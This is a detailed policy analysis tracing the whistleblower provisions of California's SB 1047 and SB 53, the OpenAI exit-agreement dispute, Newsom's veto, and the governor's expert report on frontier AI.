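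The clause would have been harder to apply to OpenAI's exit agreements. OpenAI could have argued that neither the release people signed on leaving nor the holding company's equity agreement was a term of employment. The clause would also have left the lifelong ban on criticism in place, because it protected only reports to two state officials.

Another part of the final bill, which voided any contract term that sought to waive a liability arising from a violation of the new law, might have helped more. If OpenAI had retaliated against someone for a protected report, the waiver in its exit release probably would not have shielded it from liability under SB 1047. The rule's wording was broad enough to cover workers, though it may have been aimed mainly at developers' contracts with customers, since it also banned terms that shifted liability to users of their products.

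No version protected reports to journalists. The nearest substitute was the state's power to publish complaints. The April version let the Attorney General publish a complaint without removing anything from it. The final version gave the Labor Commissioner the same power and let either official send a complaint to the governor. It also required them to remove confidential information and anything likely to endanger public safety before publishing.

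This was a sensible way to handle a whistleblower who reveals how to make a weapon. But officials decided whether to publish, and a worker could not make them do it. She also had no clear way to stop publication if she feared that colleagues would recognize her from the details.

### The anonymous process inside the company

In the April version, workers could use the internal process to report a breach of Section 22603, or false or materially misleading statements about the company's safety protocol. The final version added breaches of any other law and a company's failure "to disclose known risks to employees". That phrase could mean risks that employees face, or any risk that the company has not told them about. The second reading would be far more useful to the engineer.

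Workers needed only a good-faith belief to use the process. This standard is easier to meet than reasonable cause, because an honest worker can satisfy it with weak evidence. It suits an internal channel, where a mistaken report does less damage.

The clause expressly banned retaliation only for reports to the Attorney General or Labor Commissioner, so an employee who reported internally would have to rely on Section 1102.5. Suppose an engineer went to her managers first, as most companies would want, with an anonymous report of a danger that broke no law. If they identified her, she could have weaker protection than if she had gone straight to the state. The drafters may have expected anonymity to protect her, but it would not do so reliably in a small team.

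### Smaller penalties

The penalty for violating the clause shrank as the clause expanded. The April version let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty for any violation of the new law, which on its face included retaliation. The penalty was capped at 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A company whose model cost $100 million by that measure could owe up to $10 million for a first violation.

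The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the same percentages in June, so the change came later. The final bill kept them only for violations that caused death, injury, property damage, or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, and based them on the cost of the model's computing power. For retaliation, the bill used the penalty in Section 1102.5, which is at most $10,000, a negligible amount for a developer that could spend $100 million on training one model.

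Even this penalty might not have covered the clause's most important addition, its protection for people who report dangers that break no law. The penalty applied to a violation of the clause "that would constitute a violation of the Labor Code". Firing someone for such a report does not violate Section 1102.5 of that code, so the engineer's employer could have argued that it owed no penalty.

The Attorney General could still seek court orders, damages and legal fees. The worker could still ask a court for a temporary or preliminary order, for example to get her job back while the case continued. A drafting error affected this right too, because the final text offered it for a violation of "this subdivision", which contains no duties to violate. A court would probably have applied it to violations of the bans in the preceding subdivision.

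The smaller penalty may have been a side effect of a wider rewrite. Wiener had also agreed with the Assembly Judiciary Committee in June to restructure the bill's enforcement, and the percentage penalties narrowed for almost every kind of violation.

### What companies and trade groups objected to

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, all business groups, opposed SB 1047. When the privacy committee explained its amendments in June, it quoted the California Chamber of Commerce on two points, neither of which concerned whistleblowers. The chamber argued that developers could not know whether a model qualified for an exemption until they had trained it. It also objected to the shutdown requirement and to liability for what other people did with a model.

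In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024), Meta vice president Rob Sherman similarly warned lawmakers that the bill would harm open-source models, rely on standards that did not exist and fragment regulation. He did not mention the whistleblower clause in the quoted passage.

OpenAI commented on whistleblowers but not on how the clause should be worded. Kokotajlo had said he did not trust the company to follow its own procedures. Asked about this and about OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers, spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said company policy protected employees' rights to raise issues, according to The Markup.

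The companies had good reason to concentrate on other parts of the bill. The safety duties could delay a product or expose a developer to enormous liability. The committee's June analysis also came before the clause was expanded, so the chamber was responding to a bill that gave ordinary employees barely more protection than existing law. And after OpenAI's apology in May, any AI company that attacked whistleblower protections would have risked bad publicity. Their public objections therefore do not show whether they were content with the clause or raised it in private.

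### How far the OpenAI dispute shaped the clause

The clause was in the bill by April 16, along with its protection for contractors, unpaid advisors and officers, its anonymous process and the power to publish complaints. The dates therefore rule out OpenAI's exit agreements and the June letter as the origin of any of these.

The July expansion is different, and the best evidence about it is the June 18 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Staff opened the analysis with three paragraphs from the "right to warn" letter, which they misdated by two days and credited only to OpenAI employees, although two signatories were from Google DeepMind. They also recorded Wiener's promise to expand the whistleblower protections, and the expansion appeared about two weeks after the analysis.

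This proves that the committee knew about the letter when it secured the promise, but not that the letter was the reason for the promise. Staff used the letter to argue for the bill as a whole, choosing paragraphs about the dangers of AI and companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. They did not connect the promise to the letter or mention OpenAI's exit agreements when explaining it.

The wording of the final clause gives some further support, because it addressed two of the signatories' complaints. It protected reports of dangers that broke no law, and it stopped employers from using the terms of employment to block a report. Broad-Cavanagh fairly described the resemblance, writing that the bill "took notable steps towards" the signatories' concerns, but made no claim about what caused it.

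However, the clause did not mention former employees, vested equity or public criticism, which were the most distinctive parts of the OpenAI dispute. These would have been obvious to include if legislators had drafted the clause mainly in response to OpenAI. A lawyer could also have noticed by reading Section 1102.5, without any scandal, that it did not protect reports of lawful dangers.

The letter probably helped bring about the July expansion. It gave legislators a reason to act, from people with direct experience of the companies, just before the bill reached a committee that could amend it. But the only evidence for this is the timing and the similar wording, and a statement from Wiener or the committees would be much stronger.

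On September 9, the day SB 1047 reached Newsom, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, wrote to him in support of the bill, Broad-Cavanagh reported. The legislature had already finished the text by then.

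## The veto and the return as a whistleblower and public-compute bill

On August 21, 2024, a week before the Assembly passed SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill and support federal regulation. Two former OpenAI employees who had signed the "right to warn" letter in June, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied a day later. They addressed *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature.

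### Insiders ask the governor to sign

Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that employees will be the first to know if an AI developer is doing something seriously unsafe, so "silencing them puts everyone at risk". Their first example was OpenAI's exit paperwork, which they blamed on the lack of whistleblower protections. They also claimed that OpenAI had violated its own safety procedures by releasing GPT-4 in India, and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns.

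These examples support having some whistleblower law more than they support the one in SB 1047. Its clause would have protected reports to two state officials but left the lifelong ban on criticizing OpenAI in force. An employee could have reported a release like the one in India as a breach of the bill's safety duties only if the bill covered the model, and GPT-4 was too small. Saunders and Kokotajlo partly anticipated this objection, writing that the incidents had caused no catastrophe only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system.

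They were also asking for less than they had in June, when they wanted companies to tolerate public disclosure of confidential information as a last resort. In August they praised SB 1047 for "only protecting disclosures to government officials", which they thought respected companies' intellectual property. They were probably settling for what the bill already offered. The letter is dated August 22, the day legislators last amended the bill, so it came too late to change the clause.

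They wrote in response to OpenAI that the federal proposals it preferred would not protect whistleblowers and that Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful AI rules.

On September 9, a much larger group of insiders, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, wrote in support of the bill (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024). They included Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, and Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in May. The sentences Axios quoted from their statement concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the feasibility of safety testing. Axios itself highlighted the bill's whistleblower protections.

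Signing carried more risk at some companies than at others. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, so its current employees who signed were publicly contradicting their employer. Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, also signed, but xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had praised the bill. Anthropic had said the bill was good on balance.

Newsom also heard from powerful opponents. Axios listed Representative Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco Mayor London Breed and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* added the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had written against the bill with seven other California Democrats in the House.

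### What Newsom objected to

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. His message does not mention whistleblowers, retaliation or confidentiality agreements.

His main objection was that SB 1047 chose which AI models to regulate by the cost and computing power of their training. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous or worse. He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

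Newsom wanted any solution to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence about what they can do and how fast they are improving. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He accepted that the state might need its own rules if Congress did nothing, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for "bad actors".

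Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) reported that Newsom had found SB 1047 too burdensome for the state's AI industry. He warned about curtailing innovation, but he argued at greater length that the bill regulated the wrong things.

Newsom's silence on whistleblowers does not show that he approved of the clause. A governor has to accept or reject a policy bill as a whole, and Newsom did not need to comment on every part of a bill he was rejecting. Broad-Cavanagh titled his article on the veto "Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections", which describes the veto's effect but not the reasons Newsom gave.

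Some of Newsom's reasons for the veto apply to the whistleblower clause. It bound only the developers of covered models and their contractors, so an engineer at a company that had built only a small, specialized model would have had no protection. His complaint about strict standards for basic functions hardly applies, because a ban on retaliation does not restrict what a model may do. Whistleblowers could also supply some of the evidence he wanted, since much of what is known about a dangerous model is known only inside the company.

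Wiener responded the same day in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release from the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. He called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in evidence, and said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the text. Neither he nor the sponsors mentioned the whistleblower clause; like Newsom, they treated SB 1047 as a bill about safety duties.

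That day, Newsom also announced that his administration had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Wiener said he looked forward to working with the governor's AI safety group in the coming year.

### From one sentence to two proposals

When Wiener introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on January 7, it was a one-sentence placeholder for a bill he could write later. It stated that the legislature intended to pass a law to establish safeguards for the most advanced AI models and build the state's capacity to use AI. The law could include, among other things, the findings of the governor's working group. The placeholder imposed no duties and did not mention whistleblowers.

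Senator Scott Wiener replaced SB 53's placeholder text on February 27, 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of that draft as *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025). The new text revived two parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower clause and the plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It left out the safety duties, the shutdown requirement and the Board of Frontier Models, a proposed state agency that would have overseen the industry.

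CalCompute had been part of SB 1047 from the beginning. Senator Scott Wiener's office described it in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* as a way for startups, researchers and community groups to take part in developing large AI systems. These groups usually cannot afford the necessary chips. In 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited Washington Post figures showing that Meta was aiming to acquire 350,000 specialized chips, while Stanford University's language-processing group had 68.

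SB 53 would have set up a 14-member consortium to design the CalCompute cluster, preferably within the University of California, but not to build it. The consortium would have had to report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. This work depended on funding from the legislature. The whistleblower clause did not, so it could take effect even if CalCompute was never funded.

Wiener presented the two proposals as complementary. In his statement to the Judiciary Committee, he wrote that innovation happens when talented people have "the resources they need and the freedom to speak their minds". He argued that the bill would show "safety does not stifle success". His argument looks like an answer to Newsom's concern for innovation, though he did not mention the veto in that statement.

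Wiener did not explain there why he had chosen these two parts of SB 1047. The veto message suggests a reason, because Newsom had criticized neither of them. Wiener had just lost a bill to objections he heard too late, so he may well have started with the parts that had drawn none. The working group had published nothing by February 27, so its findings cannot have been the basis for his choice.

### Which companies and which dangers

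The Senate Governmental Organization Committee amended the bill after its hearing on March 25. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as amended on March 27, has the same whistleblower provisions as the February draft, word for word. The committee changed only the CalCompute section, adding that the consortium would dissolve once it delivered its report.

The clause applied to any "developer", defined as a person or company that had trained at least one foundation model using computing power worth $100 million or more. The draft defined a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, partly through self-supervision, and usable in a wide range of contexts. In self-supervision, the model learns from the data itself, for example by predicting the next word in a text, without people labeling each example.

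SB 53 dropped SB 1047's test based on the number of computing operations and relied on cost alone, with a threshold of $100 million. The cost was measured at market prices for rented computing, so a company could not avoid the law by owning its chips. But computing tends to get cheaper, and a company might later train an equally powerful model for less than the threshold, so Newsom's complaint about regulating only expensive models still applied.

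The definition also created a problem for workers. The chemical-weapons engineer from the earlier example needed only reasonable cause to believe that her information revealed a danger, but her employer had to actually be a developer. If she honestly but wrongly believed that the company had spent $100 million on a model, the bill would not protect her, and she might have no way to check the amount.

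Once a company crossed the threshold, the clause covered dangers from all its foundation models, including small ones. This removed the doubt about smaller models that SB 1047's definition of critical harm had created. The clause still left a gap for specialized models, the kind Newsom had warned about. A report about a tool that only designed proteins might fall outside the clause, because the tool might not be usable in a wide range of contexts.

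The danger had to be a "critical risk". The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage or deployment of a foundation model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come about in one of four ways:

- the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
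- a cyberattack
- conduct by the model, with limited human intervention, that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence)
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user

The engineer's test results would probably qualify. She would need grounds to think that the model could help someone make and release a weapon that would hurt more than 100 people. Unlike SB 1047, this draft had no exclusion for publicly available information, so her employer could not defeat her claim simply by finding the same chemistry in a textbook. The employer could still argue that the model added little to the risk.

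SB 1047 applied to "unreasonable" risks, which would have let a company defend a risky release by pointing to the model's benefits or to its own precautions. SB 53 used the phrase "foreseeable and material", which focuses on the size of the risk. Its inclusion of the word "storage" also covered an employee who feared that weak security would let someone steal a dangerous model.

### SB 53 against SB 1047's final clause

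| Element | SB 1047, final version | SB 53, March 27 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Developers of covered models, and their contractors and subcontractors | Developers only |
| Danger to people | Mass casualties, with no number given | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion |
| Other harms | Threats of similar severity | None |
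| Other matters workers may report | Breaches of the bill's safety duties | False or misleading statements about managing critical risk |
| To whom | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General, federal authorities, or colleagues with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem |
| Silencing | No use of employment terms to prevent a report | No rule, regulation or policy that prevents a report |
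| Publication of complaints | By the Attorney General or Labor Commissioner, after redaction | No provision |
| Fine for retaliation | Usually up to $10,000 | No provision |

The biggest gain for workers was protection for reports inside the company. SB 1047 had banned retaliation only for reports to the two state officials, whereas SB 53 also protected an engineer who told colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. But SB 53 left out people with authority over the employee, whom Section 1102.5 includes as recipients. If the engineer told a supervisor without that power, her employer could argue that the report was not protected.

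The draft sensibly added federal authorities to the list of recipients for whistleblower reports, since a federal agency may know more about weapons than a state's lawyers do. The list left out other California agencies and journalists. The draft also opened the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline to reports of critical risk.

SB 53 protected employees who reported false or misleading statements about how their company managed critical risk. Under SB 1047, workers could raise false statements about the safety protocol through the company's internal process. SB 53 let them report such statements to the government, but the internal process it required covered only critical risks. Protecting reports of false statements was important because the bill imposed no safety duties that a company could violate. An employee who knew that her company had skipped a promised weapons test could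 report the false promise. If the company had promised nothing, she would have to show that the model itself was dangerous.

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had told a U.S. Senate hearing in September 2024 that whistleblower protections go "hand in hand with other rules", Broad-Cavanagh reported. Without rules on AI, workers find it hard to know which reports the law protects. SB 53 dealt with part of this problem by defining the danger in numbers. A worker could compare what she had seen with the definition, though most engineers cannot confidently estimate whether an AI model might injure 80 people or 120.

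The draft gave workers less protection against restrictive contracts than SB 1047 had. It dropped the ban on using "terms and conditions of employment" to prevent a report and borrowed the phrase "rule, regulation, or policy" from Section 1102.5. A court might well treat a standard nondisclosure agreement as a company policy, but a company could argue that a contract with one person was neither a rule nor a policy. The draft also did not mention former employees, vested equity or nondisparagement, so it did no more than SB 1047 to resolve most of the issues in the OpenAI dispute.

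### Reporting anonymously and going to court

Each developer had to provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. As in SB 1047, a good-faith belief was enough to use it, and the company had to give monthly updates to the person reporting and quarterly reports to any officers and directors not accused in the report.

The draft dropped SB 1047's requirement to keep records for seven years, so an employee who sued over a report made three years earlier might find that the company no longer had it. The draft did require companies to tell employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending one every year and having employees acknowledge it.

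An employee could sue a company that retaliated against her. She first had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that her report was a contributing factor in her punishment. The company then had to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons even without her report.

Suppose the engineer lost her job three weeks after reporting, and her manager had complained about the report in an email. That would probably be enough to shift the burden of proof to the company. If the company claimed that it was cutting her whole team, it would need strong evidence, such as a list of layoffs drawn up before she reported. Section 1102.6 already places the same high burden on employers in cases under Section 1102.5, but she could now benefit from that burden even though the release she reported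 broke no law.

She could also ask a judge for a temporary order, perhaps to get her job back during the case. She would need to show reasonable cause to believe a violation had occurred, and the judge would have to consider whether her treatment might frighten other employees into silence. The order would stay in force if the company appealed. SB 53 set out this procedure in full, which avoided the drafting error in SB 1047's version.

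The draft let an employee who won her case recover her lawyer's fees, but it set no fine. SB 1047's fine had been too small to deter a large developer, so dropping it probably mattered less than adding protection for internal reports.

### A phrase left over from SB 1047

Like SB 1047, the draft of SB 53 counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors as employees if their work dealt with the risk of "critical harm from covered models and covered model derivatives". But the draft did not define any of these terms, and used critical risk and foundation models elsewhere. The undefined terms come from SB 1047, which is direct evidence that the drafters copied the definition of employee from the vetoed bill.

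SB 1047's definition did not yet mention critical harm in April 2024, so the drafters of SB 53 must have copied a later version, most likely the final one.

The mistake did not affect ordinary employees, because the definition included anyone who worked for wages. It could have affected contractors and advisors. A company could argue that an outside tester worked on critical risk from a foundation model, and that the law protected only people who worked on something else, which it never defined. A judge would probably have read the old terms as the new ones, but an outside tester would have had to speak up without being sure of that.

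The definition was also poorly suited to a law meant to protect contractors. It described a contractor as a firm and its responsible managing officer, along with any managers whom the Labor Commissioner had found responsible for a willful violation of the chapter, which makes sense in a law that punishes contractors. A self-employed chemist who tested models for pay might not count as a firm, and so could have had a weaker claim than an unpaid colleague who did the same work.

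SB 53 bound only developers, so it also dropped the protection that SB 1047's final version would have given employees of outside testing companies against their own employers.

The undefined terms were in the February draft, and the Governmental Organization Committee left them in place. Judiciary Committee staff did not point them out in their April analysis. They explained the definitions of "developer" and "critical risk" at length but did not discuss who counted as an employee, so a senator who relied on the analysis would not have learned that the bill covered contractors.

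### The sponsors' case and the Senate vote

Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode Justice (now called Encode) and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. Secure AI Project joined them, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer a sponsor.

In their coalition letter, the sponsors relied mainly on the gap in existing law and the breadth of company contracts. They also argued that an anonymous internal process would let workers raise problems "without the government needing to get involved". Companies would learn about dangers sooner, and employees would go to the authorities only if the company failed to act. However, the bill allowed employees to report to the Attorney General first.

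They described the internal process as an emerging industry norm because OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had one. This made the requirement look easy to meet, but it also meant the largest companies might have to change little. How much workers gained would depend on whether the existing processes were truly anonymous and gave regular updates, which they did not discuss in the letter.

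The Judiciary Committee's staff made the stronger argument that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate advanced AI models without inside information, so whistleblowers can identify problems that outside reviewers would miss. They called the protections "an essential safety valve". The argument supports a law that helps information reach officials, but it also raises a difficulty for SB 53, because an Attorney General's office without AI experts might not know what to do with the engineer's test results.

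Bloomberg Law described the bill in March as a slimmed-down version of the 2024 legislation. The bill met almost no resistance. The Governmental Organization Committee approved it 13 to 0, and the Judiciary Committee listed no opponents for the April 8 hearing, not even OpenAI or the business groups that had fought SB 1047.

SB 53 probably had no listed opponents because it required much less of companies than SB 1047 had. It could not delay a product, and complying with it would cost a large developer very little. Companies may also have been waiting for a later draft. The January text said the bill might incorporate the working group's findings, so there was a good chance that costlier requirements would be added. The empty list of opponents doesn't show whether companies were satisfied with the bill or waiting to see what it would become.

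The Senate Appropriations Committee amended the bill again on May 23. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) for May 27 still lists its subject as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on May 28, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis from that July. Nine senators had voted against SB 1047 in its final Senate vote in August 2024.

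*California Senate advances bill protecting AI whistleblowers* (Miller, 2025) said the bill the Senate passed would protect workers who believed their employers' AI systems posed a "critical risk" and provide resources for researchers and startups. The governor's working group published its final report less than three weeks later, on June 17.

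## What the governor's expert report advised on whistleblowers

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to study the most advanced AI models and advise the state. They were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

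*Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024) describes the co-leads' task as helping the state assess what AI systems can do and how they might develop. The co-leads planned to publish a draft report in early 2025, take comments, and give the governor and legislature a final version by summer. They wrote as individual scholars, not on behalf of their institutions.

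The update does not mention whistleblowers. The Office of the Governor of California's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), which announced the draft on March 18, does not mention them either, so the experts probably added the subject themselves.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out in its final version on June 17. About one of its roughly 50 pages covers whistleblowers. The experts wrote that they did "not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation", and their section on whistleblowers mentions neither SB 1047 nor SB 53.

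### Why insiders matter

The experts began with the gap between what AI companies know and what they publish. They cited an index that scored 14 major developers on openness in 2024, partly from reports the developers had submitted. The developers averaged 47 percent for openness about their models' risks and 31 percent for openness about what they did to reduce those risks. Employees could often tell whether leading developers used certain safeguards against model theft, such as controls on which staff could access a model, but outsiders could not.

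The public learns about these companies' practices mostly from information the companies chose or were required to release. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that employees or others may disclose more "under exceptional circumstances". Their one example from the AI industry was the "right to warn" letter. Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed that letter, reviewed their draft.

The experts called their general approach "trust but verify," meaning that the state relies on the companies' expertise but makes sure others can check their claims. Whistleblower protections help with that checking. For historical support, the experts discussed the tobacco industry, which suppressed independent research, and energy companies, whose internal documents recorded the risks of climate change. They added that they were not accusing AI companies of similar motives. Some people who commented on the draft still found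 the comparison unfair, because AI companies voluntarily publish safety reports and testing results.

The index shows that companies withhold a lot of information, but it cannot show whether that information is alarming. This uncertainty is a reason to protect the people who have access to the information.

### Breaking a promise without breaking a law

The experts then considered which disclosures a law should protect. Many existing whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations of law. As an example of what these laws miss, the experts described a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. The release may be dangerous but legal.

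The example was realistic because many AI companies had published safety policies by then, and William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had accused OpenAI of breaking its own procedures when it released GPT-4 in India. The example would also fit the engineer with the chemical-weapon results if her company had promised to withhold such a model. Without that promise, it would not describe her case, though the danger would be the same.

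The experts therefore concluded that "policymakers may consider protections that cover a broader range of activities". They wrote that these "may draw upon notions of 'good faith' reporting" in fields such as cybersecurity, where some organizations agree not to punish outsiders who look for security flaws honestly and report them responsibly. Elsewhere in the report, the experts proposed a similar arrangement for independent researchers who test AI models.

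The California Report on Frontier AI Policy does not define good faith. Good faith is usually easier to show than reasonable cause, so a good-faith standard would help an employee who has seen one frightening test result but not the follow-up tests, which her managers may have withheld.

However, a law that required only good faith could protect an honest complaint about a trivial risk, because good faith concerns the reporter's state of mind, not how serious the danger is.

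### Contractors and other outsiders

The experts wrote that most existing protections apply to all employees of an organization. They called it "a central question" whether AI protections should also apply to others, such as contractors. Wider coverage might make companies more accountable, but it would cost more because developers might need extra reporting channels and legal frameworks. The experts did not estimate the cost or say whether accountability or cost should take priority.

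The report's discussion of whistleblowers omits a good argument for covering outside testers. An earlier passage on testing before release says the public needs to know whether a developer pays its outside testers and restricts what they can disclose. A tester who is paid and restricted in this way may find a serious danger and have strong reasons to keep quiet about it.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* disputes the argument about cost. The European Union's whistleblower directive protects contractors, suppliers, shareholders, board members and unpaid advisors, and requires companies with more than 50 employees to run internal reporting channels. According to the advocacy group, most of the AI companies that California might regulate already comply with the directive in Europe and could extend those channels to California fairly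 cheaply.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry about new channels. The group's evidence that companies are happy with wider coverage is weaker because it relies on research from 2021. EU countries had until December of that year to put the directive into national law, so the research could have captured little of the directive's effect.

### What changed after the draft

The Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced that the final report incorporated public feedback. The experts had received more than 60 submissions, and academia, industry and nonprofit groups each contributed at least a quarter of them. Some people asked for a fuller discussion of whistleblower protections, including how new protections would relate to existing law.

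The experts' summary of their main revisions lists only one about whistleblowers, the addition of references to "whistleblower protections for non-employees". This most likely refers to the June report's passage on contractors. The June report therefore discusses non-employees more than the March version did, but still makes no recommendation about them.

Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, wrote the most detailed public comments on the whistleblower section. The institute published their April 8 comments, though the two wrote that the opinions were their own. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) welcomed the section and agreed that the law should protect people who report dangers that break no law, but they asked for three changes.

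**Company policies.** Both the draft and the final report describe risky conduct that would "violate company policies". Bullock and Arnold worried that legislators might read this phrase as a requirement and protect workers only if the company had broken its own rules. A company could then avoid whistleblowers by promising less in its policies. Bullock and Arnold wanted the experts to delete the phrase or make clear that they were not recommending such a limit.

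The experts kept the phrase in the final text without adding such a warning. The most natural reading is that a broken company policy is only an example, since the experts go on to suggest covering "a broader range of activities", but one more sentence would have made this clear.

Bullock and Arnold also suggested a standard for which dangers should qualify. They wrote that existing laws protecting reports of dangerous but lawful conduct base that protection on how serious and how likely the danger is. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, for example, protects government employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Illinois law has similar wording. A Colorado bill would have protected AI workers who reported a substantial risk to public safety "even if the developer is not out of compliance with any law", a phrase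 almost identical to one in SB 1047.

The final report leaves out the federal standard, which addresses one of the hardest questions about whistleblower protections. This is strange because the experts wrote that they had based their discussion of these protections on the same federal act, and they did borrow its general structure.

The draft's overview of existing protections did not mention Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. Bullock and Arnold called the section "critical context" because it already protects workers who report legal violations, so a new law that protected AI workers only for such reports would probably be redundant.

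The final whistleblower section still does not mention Section 1102.5. The experts wrote that protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones. That may be true across the country, but it could mislead a reader about California, where private employees have had substantial protection for decades. The experts acknowledged that people had asked about existing law and said they held "different views on many of these critiques", but did not say whether the question about existing law was one of them.

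Bullock and Arnold thought handling reports well might matter even more than preventing retaliation. They proposed a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, with procedures for acting on the reports it received. Companies could then worry less about leaked trade secrets, and workers would have more reason to think someone would use their information.

The experts kept a general sentence about "ensuring clarity on the process" for reporting and did not propose a hotline. This omission mattered less than the others because California's Attorney General already ran a whistleblower hotline, and the spring drafts of SB 53 opened it to reports of critical risk. Bullock and Arnold did not mention the existing hotline.

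The final text stayed close to the draft on all three subjects. The sentence beginning "policymakers may consider" probably did not change. It appears word for word in the revision Bullock and Arnold proposed in April, and they most likely copied it from the draft.

### "May consider" is not "recommend"

The experts used stronger language on other subjects. They wrote "we recommend" when advising policymakers to focus on the risks that AI adds to those of earlier technologies, and "we caution against" when discussing laws that regulate AI companies based on their number of employees.

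Neither phrase appears in the whistleblower section. The experts came closest to general support in their list of key principles, where they called whistleblower protections one of the "key instruments to increase transparency" and added that clear protections "can enable" more openness than companies offer by themselves. This language is favorable but does not specify what legislators should enact. It still gave supporters of a whistleblower law backing they had lacked, since Newsom's veto message had not mentioned the subject.

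Several accounts made the advice sound firmer. TCAI's *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report* said that the draft recommended enacting a whistleblower law. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Panel Calls for More Disclosure From Developers* (2025) reported that the group was "urging" lawmakers to grant employees protections. Both fairly convey the experts' attitude but overstate what they wrote. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, was more exact. It said that the report "suggests that policymakers consider" protection beyond legal violations and notes the tradeoffs of covering contractors.

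The report's final text does not support the press claim that the experts recommended shielding all employees, contractors and third parties. The experts observed that most existing whistleblower laws cover all employees, but they did not advise that a new law do the same. They left open whether it should cover contractors and third parties.

The claim may come from mixing two parts of the report. The experts did call for a safe harbor, which would legally protect third-party researchers who test AI models in the public interest. Companies' terms of service often prohibit such tests, and researchers who run them risk losing access to the model or being sued. The safe harbor would not cover a contractor fired for reporting a danger.

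The AI Whistleblower Initiative made the opposite error when it wrote that the experts called for protecting "few individuals", since the experts had not called for any limit.

### What the experts left to legislators

The experts took a clear position on only two points: whistleblower protections are valuable, and laws that cover only illegal conduct miss some dangerous behavior. They left most of the decisions needed to write a statute to the legislature:

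- **Who has protection.** Legislators would have to decide whether to include contractors, advisors and other outsiders. The experts did not discuss former employees.
- **How much danger is enough.** The experts gave no number of deaths, amount of damage or level of probability.
- **How sure the worker must be.** They mentioned good faith but did not choose between it and reasonable cause.
- **Who may receive a report.** They gave a company's board and a government body as examples. They did not discuss reports to journalists or the public, which the EU directive protects in some circumstances.
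- **How a worker proves retaliation.** California's existing law requires her to show that her report contributed to her punishment. The AI Whistleblower Initiative wanted the company to carry the whole burden, because the evidence is usually in its own files.
- **What happens after a report.** The experts set no deadlines for a response. The EU directive requires an acknowledgment within seven days and feedback within three months.
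- **Contracts and penalties.** In a footnote, the experts said they had deliberately avoided enforcement and nondisclosure agreements, though they called both "essential considerations".

The footnote excluded most of what had made the OpenAI dispute famous. The report gave legislators no advice on whether to void exit agreements or how large a fine would deter a company worth billions of dollars.

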